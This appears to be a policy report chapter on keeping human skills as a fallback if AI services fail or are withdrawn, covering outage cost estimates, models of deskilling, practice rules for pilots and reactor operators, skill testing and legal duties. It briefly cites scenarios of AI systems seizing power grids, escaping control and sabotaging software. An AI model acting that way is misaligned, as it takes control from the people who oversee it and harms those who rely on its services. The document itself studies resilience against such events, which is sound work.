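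| What is lost | Estimated cost | How the researchers made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPS in the United States, for 30 days | About $1 billion a day | RTI International (2019) asked experts in each industry what they would use instead |
| Satellite navigation in Britain, for 5 days | £5.2 billion | London Economics (2017) added up lost output and other losses, such as drivers' time |
| A leading cloud provider in the United States, for 3 to 6 days | $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion | Lloyd's and AIR Worldwide (2018) modelled interrupted business at 12.4 million firms |
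| Taiwan's contract chipmakers, for a year | $490 billion in sales of electronic devices | BCG and SIA worked out which devices use their chips |
| 5% to 15% of electricity in the EU and the United States, for 3 months | $2.26 trillion | Stix and colleagues multiplied the missing power by a value for each unit |

The two figures for satellite navigation are a reason to treat all the others with caution. Both come to roughly a billion a day, but Britain's economy is about a seventh the size of America's. Relative to the economy, the British estimate is therefore several times higher for much the same loss, partly because it includes the monetary value of things that don't count as output.

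The electricity figure comes from *The Loss of Control Playbook*, in which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) put prices on published scenarios of AI escaping human control. In this one, AI systems seize control of power grids, and countries pull them out of critical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues assumed that between 5% and 15% of demand would go unmet for three months, which is 82 million to 246 million megawatt-hours. They valued each megawatt-hour at $10,000 in the first case and $15,000 in the second, giving $0.82 trillion and $3.69 trillion, and took the midpoint. (The lower figure appears in their table as $0.82 billion, which is a misprint.)

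The value per megawatt-hour comes from a study of power cuts of 8 to 16 hours in Texas, and it may not apply to a shortage that lasts for months. The EU and the United States together produce about $12 trillion of goods and services in three months, so the midpoint implies that losing a tenth of their electricity would cost nearly a fifth of that output. The loss might well be smaller with planned rationing, because people would give up the least valuable uses of electricity first.

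Stix and colleagues also come closer than anyone else to estimating the cost of shutting down AI itself. They used a scenario from Critch and Russell (2023) in which a "production web" of AI-run companies does much of the world's work and people eventually have to stop it physically. Even the best case brings decades of economic dislocation. Stix and colleagues compared this to the Great Depression, when world output fell by about 15% in three years. The same fall in a world economy of $111.3 trillion would be a loss of $16.7 trillion.

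Stix and colleagues call this estimate extremely conservative because it counts only three years of damage, while the story describes decades. If output stayed 15% lower for ten years, the total would be ten times as large. But the 15% measures the damage from bank failures and collapsing trade in the 1930s, not from a loss of AI. They chose it because the story sounded about as bad. The real figure could be far lower if most uses of AI only speed up work that people still understand.

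The other estimates don't carry over to AI either. Nearly all of them concern a short or partial loss, after which the old service returns. A firm can run on its inventory for a week and catch up later, so multiplying a daily cost by 365 could greatly overstate the cost of a year's loss. It could also understate it, since a firm that survives one bad month may not survive twelve. BCG and SIA's $490 billion is lost sales rather than lost output, so adding it to the other estimates would count the cost of parts twice.

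The estimates also depend on knowing what people would do instead. A ship's officer without GPS can use radar and a chart, and RTI could ask experts how much worse that would be. For AI, the alternative is often a person doing the work unaided, and its cost depends on how many people can still do the work and how well they do it. Both change every year as some of them retire and others never learn the work. Anyone estimating the cost of losing AI would first have to find out, for each service, how much of the work people can still do without it.

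## How much unassisted practice is enough, and how can it be tested?

Checking AI output is becoming a large part of many jobs. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI now generates about three-quarters of the new code at Google, and engineers approve it. Without AI, those engineers would have to write the code and find mistakes unaided. An organisation that wants to keep these skills has to decide how much unassisted practice to pay for, and then test whether it works.

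### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, built a mathematical model of an organisation in which people and an automated checker look for the same errors. It could be a company whose staff review software changes with help from AI. In each period the company chooses how much routine work people do without AI, as practice, and how much extra training to buy. Both cost money, and people lose 15% of their skill each period unless practice or training replaces it. The company knows that skills fade and bears the full cost of every error it misses, so it chooses the amounts of practice and training that minimise its total cost, including the cost of missed errors.

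Gan and Gan compared three companies that differ only in the quality of their checker:

| | Weak checker | Medium checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught 5 periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Errors caught 10 periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

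With the strong checker, the simulated company catches almost all errors until the checker fails. Its staff then catch 21.5% of errors, not much better than the 12.6% that people with no special training would catch. Gan and Gan chose the simulation's settings to illustrate the idea and did not estimate them from any real organisation.

The staff get weaker because extra skill adds little when the checker is already good. If the reviewers' skill rises from two units to three, by the model's formula the company with the weak checker catches 76% of errors instead of 68%, while the one with the strong checker catches 99.7% instead of 99.6%. The extra skill would be worth far more if the checker failed, but failures are rare, so the company with the strong checker stops paying for it.

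This result depends on the checker doing the same job as the expert. A tool that gave doctors new measurements that only an expert could interpret might make expertise more valuable. In the model, a very strict limit on false alarms (below about 2.3%) can also reverse the result, unless the checker would catch at least half of the errors without expert help.

Letting staff get worse at finding errors can be a reasonable choice. Over a long simulated history, the company with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%. During interruptions, however, the company with the strong checker does worse, missing 41.3% against 23.0%. The long-run comparison also assumes that errors are no more common when the checker is down. If a government shut down AI because it had been sabotaging software, staff would have to search for hidden errors just after losing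 their checker. Gan and Gan point out that an attacker who could choose the timing would pick the start of an interruption, when the company with the strong checker misses 78.5% of errors.

The simulated checker is down a fifth of the time, in spells averaging about eight periods. Real AI services fail much less often, which would give a company even less reason to keep its staff in practice. But the recovery in the table is probably too fast for a lasting loss of AI, after which every company would be looking for the same few teachers. In the model, a company can buy as much training as it will pay for as soon as the checker fails, and the training takes effect in the next period.

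Rare, long losses also encourage companies to prepare late. For the medium checker, Gan and Gan kept total downtime at a fifth but compared random interruptions with long spells. With long spells, the value of a first unit of skill rose from 2.46 to 4.38 during an interruption, but fell to 1.98 while the checker was working. A company that expects its AI to keep running for years therefore has less reason to train people now, but a strong reason to do so once the AI is gone.

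An organisation could instead set a minimum, such as catching at least half of all errors during any interruption. In the model's units, running costs per period are 1.835 with the weak checker, 1.203 with the medium one and 0.701 with the strong one. Companies with the weak or medium checker already meet the minimum, so it adds nothing to their costs. It adds 0.106 for the company with the strong checker, bringing its cost to 0.807, still a third less than with the medium one. This is probably the model's most useful result for planners, because a surcharge of about 15% for practice is easier to accept than giving up a good tool.

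Reviewers can also catch more errors in an emergency by accepting more false alarms. If the strong checker failed, the staff who had it would catch 21.5% of errors while flagging 5% of good changes, or 50.6% while flagging 20%. But someone has to recheck every flagged change, and a service that has just lost its AI may have nobody to spare.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

A company that plans to retrain people after its AI fails is unprotected until the training takes effect. Gan and Gan work out how much skill the company needs at the start to get through that period.

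Let K be the skill the organisation has when the AI stops, and K\* the least it can manage with. A share q of its skill survives each period, and new training first counts after L periods. After j periods the organisation has q^j × K left. The last period it must cover with old skill alone is period L − 1, when skill is at its lowest, so it needs:

q^(L−1) × K ≥ K\*, which means K ≥ K\* × q^−(L−1)

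If people keep 90% of their skill each period and training takes four periods to count, the organisation needs 1/0.9³ = 1.372 times the minimum:

| Periods since the AI stopped | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, starting at the minimum | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| Skill, starting at 1.372 times the minimum | 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

Trainees who are already on a course reduce the reserve of skill an organisation needs. Suppose a class finishes two periods after the AI stops and adds 0.2 to the organisation's skill, which decays to 0.18 by the last period. The starting stock K must then satisfy 0.729K + 0.18 ≥ 1, so 1.125 is enough.

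The multiple grows quickly when training is slow or skill fades fast:

| Skill lost each period | Training counts after 2 periods | After 4 periods | After 12 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.37 | 3.19 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 2.92 | 51 |

If a period is a year, an apprenticeship for power-line workers lasts about four periods, and training an American anaesthetist takes twelve. No hospital could have 51 times the skill it needs. Where people forget a skill quickly and need a long time to learn it, the only protection is constant practice.

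The rule assumes that people keep getting worse while they work without AI. That may be true of rare tasks, such as recognising a fault that occurs once a year. But after a lasting loss of AI, people would do most of their work by hand every day and would probably improve. Gan and Gan accept that the reserve could then be smaller. The number of people in a trade would still shrink, however. With 40-year careers, 2.5% retire each year, which is close to the top row of the table. For a lasting loss, the rule is therefore more useful for planning staff numbers. A trade that loses 3% of its experts a year and needs four years to train new ones should start with about 10% more experts than the minimum.

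### Practice when the AI rarely fails

Singh and colleagues studied how much work people have to do themselves to stop their skill from falling. They concluded that the share rises as AI becomes more reliable. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, restates this reliability paradox in simpler notation:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h | The share of cases that people work on themselves |
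| π | The share of cases in which the AI fails (not the number 3.14) |
| φ (phi) | How fast people learn |
| γ (gamma) | How fast people forget |

People learn from the AI failures among the cases they work on, which gives φπh. They forget in proportion to the cases they leave to the AI, which gives γ(1 − h). Their skill holds steady when the two are equal:

φπh = γ(1 − h), so h = γ/(φπ + γ)

If people learn and forget at the same rate (φ = γ), they have to work on 67% of cases when the AI fails half the time, and on 91% when it fails a tenth of the time. When the AI is more reliable, people have fewer failures to learn from, so they have to work on more cases to see enough failures.

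However, when Singh and colleagues modelled a firm whose workers can't move to a competitor, more reliable AI gave the firm less incentive to keep people involved, because the firm expected to need them less often.

Bauer applied the formula to real occupations and got 92% for radiology, assuming a failure rate of 10%, and 75% for software development, assuming 30%. Bauer set the learning and forgetting rates by judgement, using published evidence as a rough guide. That evidence includes the Polish colonoscopy study, and Bauer notes that researchers dispute how to interpret it. Raising or lowering the forgetting rate by half gives results between 85% and 94% for radiology and between 60% and 82% for software development.

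The paradox comes from assuming that people learn only when the AI fails. Bauer also considered what happens if they learn something from checking a correct answer. Let κ (kappa) be the amount they learn from a correct answer as a fraction of what a failure teaches them. The formula becomes:

h = γ/(φ(κ + π(1 − κ)) + γ)

| How often the AI fails | Only failures teach (κ = 0) | Correct answers teach half as much (κ = 0.5) | Both teach equally (κ = 1) |
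|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 65% | 50% |
| 1% | 99% | 66% | 50% |

These figures again use φ = γ. The paradox weakens as κ rises and disappears when κ is 1. With Bauer's values for radiology, the share falls from 92% to 67% if κ is 0.5.

Bauer thinks κ is close to zero and cites an experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. This shows that people defer to an AI, but not how much they would learn by reading the image first and then comparing their answer with the AI's. A radiologist who reads a scan unaided gets the same practice that radiologists got before AI, whether or not the AI would have been right about it. For this kind of practice κ should be close to 1, and by Bauer's own values a department would then have to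 read 53% of its scans by hand rather than 92%. The higher figure fits people who mostly approve an AI's answers.

Singh and colleagues mention that some institutions already ask workers to commit to a judgement before they consult the AI. This could turn routine approvals into practice with little extra effort, if people take the first judgement seriously.

Handling even 53% of cases without AI would cancel much of the time AI saves, but this figure also depends on rates that nobody has measured well. If people learned ten times as fast as they forgot and κ were 1, handling 9% of cases without AI would be enough. The formula shows why practice might have to increase as AI improves, but an organisation can't use it to set a quota without testing its own staff.

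*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) describes a related effect in a different model, where people choose how much effort to make and their future skill depends on it. When AI helps them more, they try less hard, and the loss of skill can eventually outweigh the help, leaving them producing less than they would with a weaker AI. Like the reliability paradox, this is a possibility derived from assumptions, and nobody has yet observed it over the years it would take to develop.

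### Rules that already require practice

Nuclear power and aviation have required recent practice for decades. *Conditions of licenses*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an operator at an American power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. That is 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time job. After a lapse, an operator must complete 40 supervised hours, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts. For research reactors and others that don't generate power, the minimum is four hours a quarter, or six supervised hours to return. Gan and Gan add that operators practise specified emergencies every year, on a simulator where necessary, as well as taking a yearly test.

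The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. Those made in a good enough simulator count. Pilots who miss the minimum must make three takeoffs and landings in front of a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most important engine and a landing in the lowest visibility the airline may fly in. The check pilot can ask for more manoeuvres before certifying that they are proficient.

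Regaining this qualification is routine. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* reports that relief pilots on international routes have always done it in simulators, and that airlines sent many domestic pilots to simulators during the pandemic. This precedent is encouraging for a withdrawal of AI because a whole industry brought people back after a long break. But the airlines already had the simulators and check pilots, and nobody had redesigned the pilots' jobs while they were away.

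Both rules count time or events, which may not measure the skill people would need. Three landings in 90 days are weak evidence that a pilot can navigate without a computer, the kind of mental task that experienced crews struggled with when Casner and colleagues tested them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a reactor shift counts when a person fills a crew position that requires a licence. If AI took over more of the control room work, an operator might meet the minimum while practising less each year.

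American aviation regulators have faced this problem with manual flying. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), citing an increase in handling errors, encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, in training and on ordinary flights. Three years later the Department of Transportation's Inspector General audited the results. According to Gan and Gan, the auditors found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying, and was not well placed to find out how often pilots flew by hand.

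A more flexible US rule for new kinds of reactors, published in March 2026, sets no fixed number of shifts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, each plant designs its own programme for keeping operators proficient, including what they must do after a lapse, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve it. Operators must also pass a new examination at least every 24 months.

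This would let a plant base the amount of practice on how its operators perform, as Gan and Gan recommend. It would also make it easier to cut practice that looks unnecessary while the automation works. The effect on practice will depend on what evidence the NRC asks for before it approves a programme.

The NRC is also revising the rules for operators at existing plants (NRC, *The Future of Operator Licensing*, 2026). It plans to publish the final version by the end of March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

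### A test that an organisation could run

Hours of practice matter only if people can still do the work afterwards, and an organisation can test that. It first has to decide which task to test, because one process may need several skills, and counting staff can hide a shortage in one of them. For example, the machine-learning conference ICLR more than doubled its list of reviewers between 2024 and 2025, while submissions rose by 60%. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help to decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32%, so each had more papers to handle on average.

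Gan and Gan propose testing people on a task such as reviewing software, using cases they have never seen. If real errors are too rare, the organisers plant known errors in some cases and verify that the rest are clean. People review some cases with their usual AI and some without it, and the organisers also run the AI alone on the same cases. They record how long people take, because a correct answer may come too late to help. They include unfamiliar kinds of work, where an AI checker is most likely to fail.

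They also have to count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") combines the two results:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of clean cases wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.64 for 5%. Someone who guesses at random has a d′ of 0, and a higher d′ means the person is better at telling bad work from good.

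Suppose two teams each review 200 software changes without AI, and half of the changes contain a planted error:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 100 | 50 | 70 |
| Clean changes wrongly flagged, out of 100 | 5 | 25 |
| d′ | 0 + 1.64 = 1.64 | 0.52 + 0.67 = 1.20 |

Team B catches more errors, but only because it flags far more changes. If it flagged 5% of clean changes, as team A does, it would catch about 33 errors.

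With its AI switched on, team A catches 91 errors and flags five clean changes, so its d′ rises to 2.99. In the model, the squared d′ values of independent sources of evidence add together. Team A's squared d′ is 2.7 without the AI and 8.9 with it, so the AI contributes 6.2. The organisers can compare this with the AI's result when it works alone. If the AI alone catches about 80 errors, which corresponds to a squared d′ of 6.2, the team is making full use of it and adding something of its own. If the AI alone catches 91, the team is adding nothing and may be approving whatever the AI passes.

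The score also measures how far a team is from a target. To catch 90% of errors without AI, with a 5% false-alarm rate, team A would need a d′ of 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.93. Its squared score would then be 8.6, more than three times its current squared score.

The reserve rule also gives a target. Suppose the company has to catch at least half of all errors for four periods, and its staff lose 10% of their skill in each. Team A just meets the standard today, with a squared score of 2.71. In Gan and Gan's illustration, people with no special training would score 0.25, so the part that fades is 2.46. Multiplying this by 1.372 gives 3.37, and adding back the 0.25 gives 3.62, which is a d′ of 1.90. A team with that score catches 60% of errors. In this example, the team would need to catch 60% on the day the AI stops to avoid falling below 50% before help arrives.

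A single test of this size is imprecise. With 100 bad cases and 100 clean ones, the standard error of team A's d′ is about 0.25, so at 5% false alarms the team's true detection rate could be from about 31% to 69%. Using 400 clean cases narrows the range to 38–62%. Measuring how fast skill fades is harder. At the 15% loss in Gan and Gan's simulation, team A's squared score would fall by 0.37 in one period, less than half its standard error. An organisation would have to wait longer between tests, use more cases or pool the results of several teams. It would also need a record of how much each person had practised to tell slow forgetting from good training.

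The test has other limits. It measures only how well people find the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. People may also concentrate harder in a test than in ordinary work, and those who rely most on AI may avoid taking part, as some of METR's programmers did. The most important limit for a lasting loss of AI is that someone who can find an error in a pump controller may be unable to correct it, let alone write a new controller. An organisation should therefore also give people whole jobs to do without AI, such as repairing a planted fault, and record how many they finish to the required standard and how long they take.

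Gan and Gan also propose a trial of whether AI tools weaken their users' skills. An organisation would introduce a tool to its teams in random order and test everyone without it at regular intervals. It would also give randomly chosen teams extra training, to see whether that prevents a decline. Introducing the tool in random order would help to separate lost skill from other changes, such as the change in patients that may explain part of the fall in the Polish colonoscopy study. Nobody has yet run such a trial for long enough to measure lasting skill loss. An organisation that doesn't want to run one should still test its staff before introducing a new AI tool, because it can't measure their earlier unassisted skill afterwards.

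## Which skills should be kept, and who should be made to keep them?

No country could keep people in practice at everything AI does, because the practice would use up most of the time AI saves. Somebody has to choose which skills to maintain, and somebody has to pay for the practice.

*Position* outlines three research tasks for its Strategic Human Capacity Reserve, which is meant to counter both deskilling and supersession. Threat modelling would establish which losses of AI to prepare for, since a hospital would need different people for a two-week dispute with its supplier than for a permanent shutdown. Skill measurement would show who can still do the work without AI. Policy development would determine who has to keep the skills and who pays for it.

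Until somebody has done that work, the reserve has no size, budget or employer. It could be a separate corps, like army reservists who hold ordinary jobs and train for a few weeks a year, or a duty on power companies and hospitals to keep their own staff in practice. A government could count the members of a corps and protect their budget, but those members might never have seen the control room they were sent to. A company's own staff know the plant, but the company can save money by cutting their practice.

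*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly proposes a "strategic human capital reserve" of experts who maintain their skills on publicly funded simulators, and notes that governments already subsidise training in aviation, medicine and defence. Simulators would suit a corps, since its members could practise far from any real plant. However, simulators can only present faults that somebody thought to include.

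### Choosing the skills

A skill is worth keeping if its absence would do great harm, if people would need a long time to regain it, and if little else could do the job meanwhile. Multiplying the three gives a rough size for the loss:

loss = harm per day × days to regain the skill × share of the harm that no substitute prevents

Dividing the yearly cost of keeping the skill by this loss gives the yearly chance of needing it at which the practice breaks even. The table applies this to three skills in an imaginary country. The daily harm of a blackout is scaled up from the Spanish employers' estimate for April 2025, and the other inputs are invented.

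| | Restarting a power grid | Maintaining payment software | Reading medical scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per day without the skill | €2.5 billion | €200 million | €2 million |
| Time to regain it | 4 days | 30 days | 4 years |
| Share of harm that no substitute prevents | 100% | 20% | 50% |
| Loss | €10 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.46 billion |
| Yearly cost of keeping the skill | €10 million | €5 million | €100 million |
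| Practice pays if the need arises more often than | once in 1,000 years | once in 240 years | once in 15 years |

Restarting the grid is the easiest skill to justify keeping. Engineers might work out a safe sequence from the manuals in four days, but a four-day blackout would cost so much that a small trained team is worth paying for. The team would be needed only if a blackout happened while the AI was unavailable. That is rare, though losing an AI system that helps run the grid could itself cause a blackout.

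Payment software causes harm only when it develops a fault that nobody can find, and shoppers can then use cash or another card network. These substitutes would be much weaker if the other networks had also handed their software to AI. If the substitutes failed to prevent 80% of the harm instead of 20%, the loss would quadruple to €4.8 billion, and the case for keeping the engineers would be about as strong as the case for keeping the grid team.

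The skill of reading scans takes longest to regain, because a hospital would have to train doctors from other fields. It is also expensive to maintain, because the country needs many readers. For €20 million a year, the country could keep a fifth of them in practice and, if AI were lost, have them read the most urgent fifth of the scans. If those scans account for 70% of the harm, this would prevent a loss of about €1 billion each time, and the program would pay for itself if AI were lost more than once in 50 years. The same readers could also teach the others.

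The method has two weaknesses that planners can partly correct. It measures deaths and lost sales in the same unit, so health officials may prefer to rank medical skills separately. It also treats each skill as independent, although reading scans and paying by card both require electricity. Planners should therefore count the harm to every service that depends on a skill, which moves the grid team even higher in the ranking.

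### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring people to retain their skills. Article 14 requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and interrupt them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But as Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone checks that they could manage when AI is unavailable.

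Article 26 also requires an organisation to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. A hospital could therefore have to stop using its scan-reading AI immediately, but nothing in the Act requires it to be able to read the scans without it. Under Article 15, robustness "may" include backup plans but does not have to. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

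Financial firms in the EU have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. They must have continuity plans for their computer systems and test them at least once a year. They also need exit plans for suppliers that support critical functions, so that the work can move to another supplier or in-house. These rules would help a bank if one AI company withdrew its service. But the bank can comply by planning to switch to a second AI company, without showing that its staff could do the work with no AI.

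The United States has looked at manual backups for the power grid. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid prompted senators to introduce a bill in 2016, and again in 2017 and 2019. Utility Dive reported that the bill would fund research into low-tech redundancies, including "analog and nondigital control systems". The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources observed in *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) that the attack could have been worse, and that Ukraine relied more on manual technology than most American utilities did.

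Congress passed the measure that December as part of a defence act. The U.S. Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)* describes a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories, with power companies and equipment makers as partners. The Senate committee's version authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports. Companies could choose whether to take part, and the bill gave no agency the power to issue new regulations.

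The department then set up a voluntary task force, which Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* describes as a group of senior people from utilities, manufacturers, laboratories and government. It led work on a national engineering strategy, which according to ExecutiveGov has five pillars: awareness, education, development, current infrastructure and future infrastructure. The strategy may well lead to safer equipment. But a crew that has never operated a manual switch will get little use from one, and the programme does not require any utility to keep people with that experience.

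Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, found the same gap more widely. American rules already require hospitals that hold electronic patient data, grid operators and banks to plan for emergencies and recovery, but none of the continuity rules Perez examined requires the capacity to deliver the service without AI. The laws written for AI don't require it either. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, comes nearest. It would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring a switch to "a backup system or an earlier version" when AI has to stop. The bill has not passed, and a service that switched to an earlier version would still depend on AI.

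Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a defined minimum level of service during an AI interruption, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or keeping water flowing. Regulators in each sector would set the level. The authority that can order AI to stop would also need its own plan for operating without the systems it was stopping.

It makes sense to require only a minimum service, because maintaining one costs much less than maintaining a full service. The duty would still need a test, since otherwise a hospital could comply just by writing a plan. Regulators can require practice and check that it happens, as they already do for reactor operators and airline pilots.

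### Why firms keep too little skill

Firms may not want to keep skills that the public needs, because much of the harm from losing those skills falls on other people. For example, if a water company can't run its plant, it loses some revenue, but the town has no water.

Gan and Gan's model shows how strong this effect could be. With the medium checker, an organisation that bears all the harm from missed errors keeps enough skill to catch 50% of them when the checker fails. One that bears 30% of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much trained skill and catches 23%. One that bears less than about 3% pays for no training. These figures are illustrative, but it is hard to dispute that organisations keep less skill when they bear less of the harm.

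Trained people can also leave. Suppose it costs a grid company €100,000 to train an engineer, and the company expects €150,000 of benefit from the skill if the engineer stays. If a rival has an even chance of hiring the engineer straight after the training, the expected benefit falls to €75,000 and the company doesn't train anyone. The country loses, because the skill would be worth €150,000 at either company.

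Singh and colleagues trace this argument to the economist Gary Becker, who wrote in 1962 that workers would have to pay for training they could take to any employer, usually by accepting lower wages while they learned. In Singh and colleagues' own model, a firm that lets people do real work can attract better staff than one that leaves everything to AI, if people care enough about learning on the job. But this gives firms the most reason to invest in people who are already nearly as good as the AI, and beginners may get less. A firm may also train people whom another firm then hires.

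Customers can't easily reward a firm for keeping its skills, because they can't see whether it has. Bauer notes that an engineer's AI-assisted calculation looks equally good whether or not the engineer could have caught the AI's mistakes. A firm that has kept its skills could prove it by promising compensation if its work fails, since it would have to pay less often than a firm that has lost them.

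The promised payout must be large enough to make up for the times a client can't prove fault. If a client can prove fault only half the time, the payout must be twice the loss. English and American courts may strike down such a term as a penalty, and the firm may not have the money to pay. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, tested five occupations each in Britain and the United States and found that the promise could work in two of the ten cases, British software development and British auditing. Contracts also often excuse failures outside a firm's control, so such a promise would do little to prepare anyone for a general loss of AI.

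For services that people can't do without, a legal minimum is therefore safer than relying on firms' own interests. Regulators should expect firms to resist. In Gan and Gan's model with the strongest checker, requiring firms to catch at least half of all errors adds almost twice as much cost for a firm that bears 30% of the harm as for one that bears all of it, because the first firm would otherwise have kept even less skill.

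Who should impose the duty depends on the skill. A grid regulator could make restart drills a condition of the operator's licence and let customers pay pennies each through their bills. Financial supervisors already inspect banks' continuity tests, so they could require one test a year with every AI system off. Hospitals that train people to read scans would lose some of them to other hospitals, which is a good reason for a health ministry to pay for those posts or for all hospitals to share the cost.

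Governments can also use their own contracts to keep skills in practice. Frimpong suggests procurement as one way to enforce proper procedures for retiring AI systems. A ministry could likewise refuse to buy an AI service unless the supplier helped the ministry's staff practise working without it.

Park and colleagues ask how capable AI should become in a field before such measures become compulsory. Capability is an awkward trigger, because even an excellent system doesn't harm anyone's skills if nobody relies on it. It would be more direct to act when people's unassisted test scores approach the minimum the service needs. Park and colleagues also recommend watching skill measurements for early signs of trouble, which would require organisations to start collecting them.

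### Where new experts would come from

A legal minimum can protect skills only while there are people who have them. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, October 2026) reported that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in the autumn of 2026. Undergraduate programmes lost 18% of their students over two years, so the fall in the first year must have been about 6% or 7%. Graduate programmes lost 27% over the same two years, which could matter more for a recovery because universities recruit many of their teachers from these programmes.

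These figures don't yet show a shortage. Computing had been one of the fastest-growing fields, so the country still trains many programmers, and a student who avoids a field with few job openings is making a reasonable choice. But a degree takes four years, so if a government noticed a shortage in 2032 and enrolled more students that year, they would not graduate until 2036.

Graduates also need junior jobs. Buteau, in *AI can drain the expert pipeline before anyone notices*, summarises Nolan Lovett's argument that many professions renew their expertise through junior work. New lawyers, for example, learn by researching cases and drafting documents. AI does much of this work well, so a law firm can stop giving it to beginners without any immediate loss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls the result the "Missing Junior Loop" and warns that if a generation never learns to check machines independently,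 people will have to rely on AI to check AI.

Employers can keep some of this work for learners without giving up AI. Singh and colleagues report that Shell, the oil company, makes early-career employees frame a problem themselves before they use AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes software that tracks what each junior can do and assigns them tasks slightly beyond it, which should teach them more than watching an AI agent work. Both approaches slow work somewhat, so firms that worry about losing the people they train may not adopt them unless someone else helps pay.

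Some professions have started asking their members to show that they understand their work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will require each paper submitted for 2027 to come with a video of an author explaining it. Its programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference allows authors and reviewers to use AI. By November it had publicly listed 1,665 submissions, about twice the usual number.

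The video is a useful test because a person who can explain a proof can probably help to repair or teach it. It doesn't show whether that person could have found the proof, and an author could rehearse the explanation with an AI system. Still, it costs very little and needs no new law. A power company could ask engineers to record a similar explanation when they approve a change written by AI, and archive the recordings.

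### Skills that can lapse

Some skills are not worth keeping. Paying clerks to stay quick at long division after pocket calculators arrived would have wasted a lot of money, and many of the tasks that people now hand to AI may be just as dull. Practice also takes time that doctors could spend seeing patients.

Under the selection method, long division does not need to be kept. Calculators are cheap, last for decades and are already owned by millions of people, so they would prevent nearly all the harm from losing the skill. An adult who had forgotten long division could relearn it in an afternoon. No supplier can switch calculators off remotely, and nobody expects them to become dangerous. Few AI services meet all these conditions today, although a small model that checks spelling on a laptop may come close.

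Part of a skill may be worth keeping after the rest is lost. A nurse doesn't need to work out a dose on paper, but should notice when the answer on the screen is ten times too high. For drafting routine letters or formatting spreadsheets, even the ability to spot errors may be unnecessary. Organisations should still choose deliberately which skills to let go and record which substitute they are relying on, because the case for letting a skill go changes if the substitute disappears.

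### Spare providers, stored chips and local models

Preparing people may seem wasteful when a company could buy more AI. Keeping 400 extra clerks on standby at €50,000 each would cost a benefits office €20 million a year, while a few servers in the basement running an open-weight model might cost a few hundred thousand euros and be ready the same day. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need few or no skilled people in reserve if a second checking system remains good enough or the work can safely wait.

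For an outage or a withdrawal, a spare AI system is often the better choice, provided it is separate from the main one. Suppose each of two AI providers is down 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down together for less than an hour a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a cause they share, such as one data centre or one network, both are down together for more than nine hours a year.

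Two systems can also share a fault while both are running. Gan and Gan give the example of a second model that relies on the same incorrect reference material as the human reviewer. If two models share an incorrect source in the same way, the spare model would approve the resulting mistake instead of catching it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that such correlated errors will grow where AI checks AI.

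Stored chips and local models avoid dependence on a distant data centre, but someone has to start the machines regularly, replace failed parts, update the model when the work changes, and test whether it can handle a normal day's cases. While the machines last, local models could give an organisation time to retrain its staff, which makes them a good complement to a human reserve.

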